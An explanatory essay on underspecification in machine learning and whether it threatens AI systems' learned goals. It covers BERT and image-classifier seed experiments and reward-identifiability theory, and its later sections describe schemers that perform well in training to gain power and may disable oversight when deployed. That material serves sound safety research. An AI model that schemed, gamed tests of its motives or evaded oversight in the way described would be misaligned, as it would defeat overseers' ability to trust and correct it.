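# Underspecification as a threat model for learned values and goals

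## What underspecification is and what it showed in language and vision

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it can return several models that score equally well on new data of the kind they trained on but behave differently on another kind of data. The best-known demonstration comes from language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentences like those in training, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on sentences where the answer depends on who did what to whom.

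AI safety researchers have since asked whether the same thing can happen to a system's values or goals. If two runs of the same training procedure can get the same score but handle grammar differently, perhaps they can also behave equally well in tests but have different goals, and then no number of familiar test cases would tell them apart. The original results do not settle this, because they concern errors about syntax, blurred photographs and retinal scans. How far they extend to values and goals depends on what varied in those experiments and by how much.

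### Training, testing and chance

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output. The base version of BERT has 110 million weights. Training sets them by running a batch of examples through the network, computing a loss (a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct ones), moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this thousands of times. Developers keep back some examples, and the network's score on this held-out set shows whether it has learned something that works on new cases or has only memorised old ones. Held-out examples are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same kind of data as the training set. Data of a different kind, such as pencil sketches for a network trained on photographs, are out-of-distribution.

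Training involves chance because the computer draws the starting weights at random and usually shuffles the examples. A single number, the random seed, fixes both. When a developer repeats training and changes only the seed, the differences between the results are called run-to-run variation. A tiny change is enough to produce it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, multiplied one weight of an image classifier by 1.001 before training and changed nothing else. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds.

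Language models are usually trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text. BERT was trained to fill in blanked-out words, while the models behind today's chat assistants are trained to predict the next word or word fragment. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller data set with a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, which McCoy and colleagues used on BERT, each input comes with a correct output for the model to reproduce.

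### One hundred copies of BERT

The task was natural language inference. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must output "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. MNLI, the training set, contains such pairs from many genres of English. For instance, if the premise is that somebody lives in Carrollton and the hypothesis is that he has a house there, the correct label is "neutral". All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and went through the training data three times. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier that produces the label from BERT's output.

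On held-out MNLI pairs, the copies were similar in both their overall accuracy and the labels they gave to individual examples. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 examples. All 100 copies were right about 6,526 examples, and all 100 were wrong about 526.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a harder test designed to catch models that reach correct answers by shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This often works in ordinary text, but HANS contains pairs on which it fails, such as the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". The hypothesis uses the same words but swaps the subject and object, so it does not follow from the premise. A model that relies wholly on word overlap gets every item of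 this type wrong. The 100 copies averaged 19% accuracy on these items, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. On a related type, where a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates the subject from its verb, their accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

These ranges support only limited conclusions. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so random guessing scores 50%, and even the best copy got a third of the swapped sentences wrong. The copies differed in how often they relied on a bad shortcut, rather than dividing into some that had learned English grammar and others that had not. McCoy and colleagues found large variation in only one of the six main categories of HANS items, and much of HANS showed hardly any. On passive sentences ("The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers), no copy scored above 4%. This is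 a shared error, meaning that every copy departs from the intended behaviour in the same way, so retraining with a new seed would never have exposed it.

Their explanation for that variation was that many different settings of the weights reach about the same low loss, and that nothing in the procedure favours one of them, so small accidents decide. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, went on to map part of this terrain with the same fine-tuned models. From two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ one can construct a whole line of intermediate models,

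$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and measure the MNLI loss of each. Between two copies that both did well on the word-overlap part of HANS, the loss tended to stay low all the way along. The same held between two copies that both did badly. Between a good copy and a bad one it tended to rise to a barrier in the middle. The copies thus fell into two clusters, one that relied on word overlap regardless of order and a larger one with some sensitivity to sentence structure (and with shortcuts of its own that depend on that structure). On a second task, the recognition of duplicate questions, runs deep inside either cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, so longer training would not have rescued them.

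The models were only approximately equally good in-distribution, since MNLI accuracy differed significantly between the clusters. The variation within the narrow range of 83.6% to 84.8% was therefore not pure noise, and a large enough held-out set might have separated the two groups without HANS.

In a later comparison, *Generalization in NLI* (2021), switching training programs changed out-of-distribution accuracy on HANS more than a typical change of seed did. Over 16 runs of BERT's base version, the standard deviation was 0.2 points on MNLI and 4 points on HANS as a whole. But the average HANS score was 69% with one training program and 54% with another, while MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84% with both. The larger version of BERT reached 78% on HANS, so some of the failure was due to small model size, though three runs are too few to tell whether the larger model is also more consistent.

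### The definition, and what it leaves out

The general account comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They define a pipeline as the full procedure that a developer follows to train and validate a model, and they count a pipeline as underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equivalently strong test performance. Write $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$ for the error rate of model $h$ on data from the training distribution $D$, and $D'$ for some other distribution that matters in use. The worrying case is a pair of models $h_1$ and $h_2$ from one pipeline for which

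$$\mathrm{err}_D(h_1) \approx \mathrm{err}_D(h_2) \quad\text{but}\quad \mathrm{err}_{D'}(h_1) \neq \mathrm{err}_{D'}(h_2).$$

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plainer version for general readers, describes a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The pipeline enforces accuracy on held-out data, but whether the model meets the developers' other requirements may depend on the random seed, the order of the data or the hardware.

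Underspecification differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones from the same source, which a held-out test detects. Models from an underspecified pipeline all pass that test because they have learned something that works on new examples, but they have not all learned the same thing.

Underspecification is hard to distinguish from ordinary distribution shift, since in both cases the failure appears on unfamiliar data. If a clinic photographs its sickest patients with one particular camera, traces of that camera in the images help to predict disease there. Training for the highest accuracy at that clinic will produce models that use those traces, so every run will fail at a second clinic with different habits. A model could do well at the second clinic only by being less accurate at the first, which D'Amour and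 colleagues call a structural mismatch. If instead a lesion's shape and fine texture predict disease equally well at the first clinic, but only the shape is visible in the second clinic's images, a model that relies on shape can do well at both without losing accuracy at the first. The problem is then underspecification, because the pipeline can produce this model but nothing in training favours it over one that relies on texture. A structural mismatch calls for different data or a different objective, whereas underspecification calls for a further test or constraint that picks the better model from those the pipeline can already produce.

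The definition applies to the whole pipeline, not to the data alone. A data set may be compatible with several rules while the pipeline returns the same rule every time because of its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit equally well. In that case the data underdetermine the rule, but the pipeline is not underspecified. Models trained from a hundred different seeds will agree, possibly on the wrong rule, so their agreement shows only that the pipeline is consistent.

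### Photographs and retinal scans

For images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the seed. They then tested the copies on ImageNet's own held-out photographs and on ImageNet-C, which contains the same photographs after damage such as blurring, pixelation or a change of contrast. In the paper's 2020 preprint, the standard deviation of accuracy is 0.1 percentage points on the clean photographs and ranges from 0.3 to 2.4 points on the damaged ones, depending on the type of damage, with only pixelation reaching 2.4. D'Amour and Heller's summary describes the variation as larger by "orders of magnitude", which overstates ratios of 3 to 24. The pattern persisted in much bigger models that had first trained on 300 million images, when only the seed of the fine-tuning stage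 changed.

How much of even the 0.1 is real? A test set is a finite sample, and a run can do well on it by luck. Jordan separated the two components. For a test set $S$ of $n$ examples, the expected variance of scores between runs is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_S(h))\big] = \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}(h)) + \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_{x,y}(h))\big].$$

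The first term on the right reflects true differences in quality between runs, which would remain even with unlimited test data. The second arises because each run gets a few borderline examples right or wrong by chance, and it shrinks as the test set grows. Jordan estimated the second term from many repeated runs and subtracted it. Across 1,000 ResNet-18 models, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the observed standard deviation on ImageNet was 0.118 points, but the true standard deviation was only 0.034. On collections of sketches, artistic renditions and objects in odd positions, the true standard deviation was between 0.18 and 0.26, five to eight times as large.

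So the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data still appears under a much stricter measurement, and it is larger in relative terms but tiny in absolute terms. Jordan calculates that, among 50 runs, we should expect to find two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than one point. The same kind of experiment gave a standard deviation of 17 points for BERT on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. Both results show that models differ out of distribution, so anyone who uses this finding in an argument about AI goals should state how large an effect the argument needs.

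Jordan also found that a run's score on one shifted test set predicted almost nothing about its score on another, so no seed was robust in general. Scores on sketches and artistic renditions were weakly correlated, since the renditions include many sketch-like images, but for nearly all other pairs the score on one test set explained less than 1% of the variance on the other. Runs can also differ in-distribution. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on a small paraphrase task, the true standard deviation across runs was about 2 points on in-distribution data, ten times that of the base version.

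In medicine, D'Amour and Heller describe models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team trained several models with different seeds and tested them on images from a camera type that was not in the training data. Performance on the new camera varied more between seeds than one would expect from the standard held-out results. A hospital with that camera could not have relied on held-out scores to choose among the models. With photographs of skin conditions, the seed affected accuracy for patients of particular skin types, although overall accuracy held steady. Neither pipeline was a finished medical product. Medical imaging researchers still struggle with the problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds seed variation to an existing statistical test of whether a new method outperforms an old one, and finds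 that such claims then require more evidence.

The result in this group that comes closest to a question of values concerns gender. D'Amour and colleagues found that language models built on BERT relied more or less on correlations such as the one between gender and occupation, depending on the random seed. Most developers would care a good deal which of those models they had, but they could not distinguish them by ordinary accuracy. The result still only shows which cues a model uses to make predictions, since the experiment did not have the models choose between options.

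### Repeating the pretraining

All of McCoy's copies started from the same pretrained BERT. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the spread might be wider if the pretraining varied too. The MultiBERTs, a family of BERT models pretrained from different seeds, later let others study this question on real text. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied it in a small artificial world where they could see the cause. They pretrained 278 Transformers (the network design behind nearly all current language models) on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements never gave a city's coordinates, so each network had to form its own internal map. They then fine-tuned the networks on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four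 cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

The final pretraining losses fell within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, the median run correctly answered 89% of held-out questions of the familiar type, but accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. In most of the runs Yang and Park checked, the pretraining seed mattered far more than the fine-tuning seed, which varied in the BERT experiment.

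The better runs differed from the others in their internal map. When Yang and Park trained a poor run to imitate a good run's outputs on pretraining text, the two agreed on 83% to 84% of next tokens, up from 81%, but the poor run failed on mixed questions exactly as before. When they trained it to imitate the good run's internal activations, its accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 27% or 28%. Two pretrained models can therefore produce very similar text and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Developers shape much of a model's conduct in fine-tuning, so this kind of variation may matter more for values than the kind McCoy and colleagues measured. The evidence is limited because the experiment used a toy world, 216 of the 278 runs never rose clearly above the floor on mixed questions, and those that did better also tended to do somewhat better on familiar ones. But copying activations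 also helped in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, where it raised accuracy on a two-step reasoning test from 26% to 40%.

### From accuracy to values

Developers seldom teach values through labelled right answers alone, so the later evidence involves other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives a number, the reward, that marks how well it did; training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In a video game the score can serve as the reward. No such counter exists for a helpful or honest answer. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the usual formulation the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

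$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, the reward model predicts an even split, and its prediction becomes more confident as the difference grows. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the language model to produce answers that score highly. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Both approaches are preference-based fine-tuning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples.

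Underspecification could arise at any of these points. Two reward models might predict held-out comparisons equally well but score an unusual answer differently. Two game-playing agents might collect the same reward in training but head for different things once the level changes. This would be goal misgeneralization if they stayed competent while pursuing something other than the intended goal. Whether this happens has to be tested, and an experiment that showed it would have to meet conditions that not all of the studies of syntax and images needed to meet.

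Values must be measurable separately from skill. A BERT copy that mislabels swapped sentences is bad at the task and has no competing aim. Testing for a difference in values requires a situation where the system could competently carry out either of two options, and its choice depends on what it favours.

The runs must also perform equally well on held-out cases like those they were trained on, earning the same reward or predicting the same preferences. The comparison needs enough cases to distinguish real differences from chance. If one run was already slightly worse in training, as one of the BERT clusters may have been, a better version of the ordinary test would have caught the problem.

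Finally, the runs must choose differently elsewhere, by more than sampling noise, and each run's choices should be consistent with one another. A system that values honesty less than the others do should show it in many different situations. Jordan's image classifiers lacked this consistency, since a run's result on one unfamiliar dataset barely predicted its result on the next. The BERT copies come closer, because knowing a copy's cluster helped predict its behavior on more than one type of sentence.

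## The view that training leaves a model's goals open

Many AI safety researchers expect differences of this kind to arise, and to matter far more than errors about grammar. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) illustrates why with a toy case in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In all the training mazes, the doors happen to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will therefore earn the same reward, and would continue to do so in new mazes with red doors. In a maze that contains a blue door and a red object, both agents would still navigate well, but the first would go to the door and the second to the red object.

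The general argument has five premises:

1. More than one goal would lead a system to do well on the training data.
2. Held-out cases of the same kind cannot tell these goals apart.
3. The training procedure may return a system with any of them.
4. In use, the system meets situations where the goals call for different actions.
5. In those situations the system keeps its skills, so it pursues whichever goal it has effectively.

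If all of this holds, a developer could use a correct reward, get an excellent test score, and still release a system that skilfully pursues a goal nobody intended. A different random seed might have given a better system, and the developer would have no way of knowing.

If we replace "goal" with "rule", the BERT experiment on syntax supports everything on the list except the claim about skills, though "any of them" is too strong. A rule that handles passive sentences correctly presumably also fits MNLI, yet none of the 100 copies came close to learning it. The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise, that training may return at least two of the fitting solutions and that they differ in ways that matter. The image classifiers support less than that because they differed so little.

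The argument adds two new claims. The first, that what is true of learned rules is also true of learned goals, rests on analogy. The second is that a model's competence can carry over to unfamiliar input when its goal does not. BERT's errors are no evidence for this, because they were failures of skill. The second claim matters a great deal because a system that fails on unfamiliar input is a nuisance that people usually notice, whereas one that stays capable can do a lot of damage before anyone notices that it has the wrong goal.

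### Goal misgeneralization and proxy goals

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the outcome that the argument predicts. In the paper's terms, a model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, would get it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model trained with correct feedback is capable of the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. If the designers rewarded the wrong thing, the failure is specification gaming instead.

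One of their examples is an agent in a three-dimensional game that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. During training, a bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own reward. It still steered skilfully around obstacles. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That is also a failure to generalise, but it is not goal misgeneralization, because the agent no longer pursued any goal competently. It also scored better than the agent that followed the wrong bot, because doing nothing usually earns about zero in this game and following the wrong bot earns much less.

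The definition of goal misgeneralization concerns only behaviour, so researchers can test whether a model meets it, and a model can do so without any internal representation of a goal. The definition doesn't require that other training runs would have turned out differently. An agent might follow the bot in every run, which would be goal misgeneralization without underspecification. Shah and colleagues attribute the choice between two solutions that fit the training data to a mixture of inductive bias and random effects. The same uncertainty applies to the best-known example, an agent that learned to run to the end of each level in the game CoinRun rather than to collect the coin there.

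Hubinger and colleagues had described a more specific version of the problem three years earlier. They were concerned with mesa-optimisers, which are models that search through possible plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the model. Training selects a model based on its behaviour, without direct access to that objective. The model may therefore end up with a proxy goal, which differs from the intended objective but is correlated with it in the training environment.

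A proxy can be correlated with the objective in different ways. Suppose a cleaning robot's goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot's goal is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor because the dust is there, and it stops being useful when it notices the soil in a potted plant. Cleaning the floor is a side effect of pursuing the first goal and a means of achieving the second. In ordinary rooms, both robots would behave like one whose goal is clean floors.

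Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour proxies over the real objective. A system that pursues only the real objective has to work out each time which actions will serve it, which takes computation and invites mistakes. A system that directly pursues a reliable proxy can skip that work. They compare this with evolution. If humans cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the child's chances of having children twenty years later. Instead, the child just dislikes pain. They offer this only as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

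Richer feedback may not settle which goal a system learns. In one example, a lamp lights up only when a button has been pressed ten seconds earlier, and the reward depends on the lamp. A careful statistician could tell from the record of rewards that the lamp matters and the button does not, because the reward arrives only when the lamp lights up. But a system that wants to press buttons and a system that wants light will both press the button as often as they can. They therefore earn identical rewards, which give training no basis for changing one into the other. So more goals "fit the training data", in the sense that they produce the same rewarded behavior, than the statistician would consider compatible with the data.

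Hubinger and colleagues infer from this that most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will have a wrong goal, because many wrong goals fit and only one right goal does. Critics of such counting arguments attack this inference because it depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that researchers understand very poorly when training produces an internal optimiser. The definition from Shah and colleagues does not require an internal optimiser.

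### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning theory has exact versions of the claim that several goals fit the same behaviour. In the standard setting, a system in state $s$ takes an action $a$, ends up in a new state $s'$ and receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, change the reward to

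$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

and leave the set of optimal policies unchanged.

To see why, add up the extra terms along any path that starts in state $s_0$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting state remains. All policies that start there gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Engineers use such shaping terms to speed up learning, for instance by giving a robot a small reward for each step towards its destination. The formula subtracts this reward when the robot walks away again. Otherwise the robot could keep collecting reward by walking back and forth, and Ng and colleagues traced several well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that lack the required form. They also proved a converse,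 that apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding such a term is the only change that is safe without further knowledge of the environment.

This result is less alarming for the threat model than it may look. It means that infinitely many rewards are compatible with any optimal behaviour, so nobody can recover a unique goal by watching a system. But a system that maximises $r'$ has the same optimal actions as one that maximises $r$ in every environment with the same discount $\gamma$, including untested ones. The number of goals that fit the behaviour is therefore a poor measure of danger, which arises only if some of those goals lead to different actions in situations the system will actually encounter.

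Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this observation into a general test. They studied systems that infer a reward function from data, and they call a reward partially identifiable if even unlimited data leaves several candidates. Let $f(r)$ be the data that a reward $r$ would give rise to, and let $g(r)$ be whatever one wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The leftover ambiguity is harmless for this purpose if

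$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2) \quad \text{for all } r_1, r_2.$$

How much human comparisons reveal about a reward function depends on the data, and whether that is enough depends on the purpose. If people compare short stretches of behaviour, and their choices follow the same kind of logistic formula that reward models use, then unlimited comparisons of every possible pair determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. If people compare only whole episodes, certain shaping terms stay undetermined, as do the rewards for anything the system cannot reach. Noisy judges are more informative than perfectly accurate ones, because how often they make mistakes shows how much better one option is than the other. Judges who never err reveal only the order of the options, which is not enough to choose between gambles.

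Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data they examined are good enough for computing an optimal policy, provided the system acts in the environment the data came from. This counts against the threat model because the ambiguity exists but does no harm in that environment. However, the guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot waiter can carry a glass across a room by a short route over tiles or a long route over carpet. It breaks the glass one time in ten on the tiles and never on the carpet, but the carpet route makes it late. The table compares the reward the owner intends with a perverse one that gives points for broken glass. Both give 3 points for the late delivery over carpet.

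| | Glass arrives by tiles | Glass breaks on tiles | Average on dry tiles (10% break) | Average on wet tiles (50% break) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 10 | −50 | 4 | −20 |
| Perverse reward | −1 | 49 | 4 | 24 |

On dry tiles the averages are $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ and $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 49 = 4$. Both are greater than 3, so a robot with either goal takes the tiles every time, and held-out trials on the same floor would never distinguish the two goals. After somebody mops the floor, half the glasses carried over the tiles break. The robot with the intended goal switches to the carpet. The other robot stays on the tiles and breaks half its glasses, although it is fully able to go round them. This fits the definition of goal misgeneralization.

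The two rewards differ by what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which shifts reward among the possible outcomes of an action and keeps its average the same. They prove that a small change of environment can make this kind of ambiguity almost unlimited. Let $x$ be the reward for a glass that arrives by the tiles and $y$ the reward for one that breaks. To match the intended reward on dry tiles and have an average value $L$ on wet ones, the numbers must satisfy

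$$0.9x + 0.1y = 4, \qquad 0.5x + 0.5y = L.$$

These equations have a solution for every $L$. Setting $L = -20$ gives the intended reward, and $L = 24$ gives the perverse one. The general theorem applies whenever an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the training environment and the new environment. In every such case, for any value, some reward function fits the training environment perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment.

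The theorem shows that the perverse reward exists, but this is no reason to think that training would produce it. The theorem also depends on rewards that vary with the outcome of an action. This kind of ambiguity would disappear if the reward depended only on the state and the action. Asking whether a whole glass is better than a broken one would also expose the perverse goal. Comparing outcomes can therefore rule out goals that observing the robot's choices cannot.

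However, the match in the table is closer than it needs to be. If training acts only on what the robot does, as in the case of the button and the lamp, then a robot that dislikes an intact delivery by 1 point could value a broken glass at anything above 39 and still choose the tiles. The reward signal would record every breakage as a loss of 50, but training would have nothing to correct in a robot that makes the best available choice on a dry floor. Real data sets are also finite, so they leave more possibilities open than the unlimited data in these theorems.

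### Goals, planning and simplicity

All of this assumes that the system is good at achieving its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied machines that learn human preferences by observing people, but their mathematics applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a reward $r$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into a policy, $p(r) = \pi$. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases.

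An observer who sees only the policy cannot recover the pair. In fact any reward at all is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The most striking case is the reversed pair. Define the planner $-p$ by $(-p)(r) = p(-r)$. Then

$$(-p)(-r) = p(r) = \pi,$$

so an agent that pursues $r$ sensibly behaves exactly like an agent that has the opposite goal and consistently goes about it the wrong way. A customer who always orders tea may like tea. She may also detest it and be perfectly incompetent at getting what she likes.

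Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor does not rule out the second story, even though it seems absurdly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and in any reasonable programming language two minus signs add very little length. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest available, such as one in which the agent wants nothing and just happens to act as it does. They argue qualitatively, without proof, that the account people would accept is longer, because it has to specify each bias and its strength, including why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour must add normative assumptions, for example about what counts as roughly rational, and they compare this with David Hume's point that no "ought"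 follows from an "is" alone.

More environments would have exposed the perverse waiter, but they do not help with the reversed pair. An agent with the opposite goal and an equally backward planner does what the ordinary agent does in every situation. The pair is therefore harmless as it stands, but it becomes dangerous if the planner changes and the reward does not. This could happen if engineers gave an inferred reward to a better planner, or if a system became more competent by itself. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist. It is an excellent cleaner until its understanding of the world improves. This robot could fail in the same room where it trained, whereas in the argument with five premises, the goals lead to different behavior because the situation changes.

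The general difficulty is older than modern machine learning. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date and found to be green, and to things not examined before then that are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after the date. Which word is simpler depends on the language one starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" as basic words would need the date to define "green". Armstrong and Mindermann face a similar problem because the length of a program depends on the programming language, so they have to restrict their results to reasonable languages.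 Goodman's own answer was that people extend the words that have served them well in past predictions. In a neural network, inductive bias plays this part. Someone who predicts a wrong goal therefore needs to show that a network might really learn it, as well as that it fits the training data. "Go to red things" is a far more plausible candidate than "go to doors until 2030, then avoid them".

### Recent versions of the argument

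Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to work out which goals a network might learn. Their unit of analysis is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns that produced highly rewarded actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about some result. One can then ask which motivations would cause behaviour that secures their own influence on the finished system.

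In a simplified model where reward alone decides this, they find three kinds of motivation that do as well as possible. A fitness-seeker wants reward itself or influence over the deployed system. A schemer wants something it can achieve only later, such as a world full of paperclips, and earns reward in order to be deployed and gain power. A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motivations, such as passing test cases and pleasing the reward model, that together earn maximal reward. A follow-up post by Mallen, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that all three lead to the same behaviour in training. In deployment, the schemer may try to disable oversight, while a kludge may behave much as it did in training. The post compares this with people, whose appetites for status, risk or novelty were all useful to some of our ancestors and now lead to very different careers.

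This is a more careful form of the premise that several goals fit, because it explains how training would reinforce each candidate. If the reward is flawed, however, the goal the developers intended is not among the candidates, since a system that always did as they wished would sometimes lose reward. The result would then not count as goal misgeneralization, because the feedback was at fault.

Mallen and Shlegeris argue that which of the three training produces depends on "implicit priors", which cover everything apart from selection on behaviour, including the simplicity of a goal, the number of goals of each type, the cost of extra reasoning, and habits left over from pretraining. They do not conclude which of the three is most likely. They note that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without exploiting reward flaws that would have earned them more reward, because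 they never tried the relevant actions, and that these models' behaviour stays closer to that of the pretrained model. This is some evidence against treating every goal that would earn maximal reward as a realistic outcome of training.

The model also does little to explain differences between seeds. If each change that training makes to a system's motivations depends heavily on earlier changes, small accidents early on could lead to different goals. Mallen and Shlegeris find such path dependence somewhat plausible, and say that if it is strong, their model would not help much in predicting motivations. Mallen's follow-up adds that reflection, which the model leaves out, may turn out to be the dominant cause of AI motivations.

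Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, had already examined the most worrying of these possibilities. He argues that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power later, a very wide variety of goals would give a system a reason to do so. Such a goal need not resemble the task in the way that red things resemble red doors. It would also undermine broader testing, because a system that recognises a test of its motives can behave well on it, however unfamiliar the scenario. Carlsmith nevertheless put the probability of scheming at only about 25% for a capable, goal-directed system that understands its own situation and is trained with standard methods. He is reassured partly because performing well may not be such a good way to gain power, and partly because a schemer has to spend effort on plotting, which may worsen its performance. Training would then select against schemers even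 if they outnumber the alternatives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the boldest statement of the view in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask why an AI would pursue anything except what its training aimed at, and answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." Their example is an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, but it might also have come to like smooth movements of its arm, approving looks from its owner, or bright colours. They think it would most likely end up with many such preferences, and that no one can predict what it would pursue if it became much smarter.

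Many motives would be enough to get the barn painted, but the example does not show that training is about as likely to produce one as another. The unpredictability that Yudkowsky and Soares describe requires something close to that. One reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post made this objection to counting arguments, saying they are invalid without some account of what neural networks tend to learn. If a network trained on most of the internet is far more likely to learn "paint the barn as asked" than a fondness for smooth arm movements, it hardly matters how many other motives would also have worked.

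## The view that training and pretraining settle how values generalise

Belrose and Pope (2024) developed this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticise a counting argument in Carlsmith's report on scheming. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, whereas a model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. There are therefore more possible schemers, and other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer mean only that the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope reject both versions. They hold that the number of goals compatible with good performance is not evidence of which goal training finds, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or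 less.

They make the case with a parody, which argues that training should nearly always overfit. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but one that merely fits its training examples can do anything elsewhere, so there are vastly more networks of the second kind. In practice, training rarely overfits.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives

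$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

ways of assigning an answer to every pair. The training set contained 992 problems. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of the assignments get all 992 right, and almost all of those are hopeless on the rest, since a random one answers a new problem correctly one time in 19,999. The networks generalised to new problems anyway. Wider networks, which can represent more functions, should do worse if the count mattered, but they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

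### Bad solutions that training avoids

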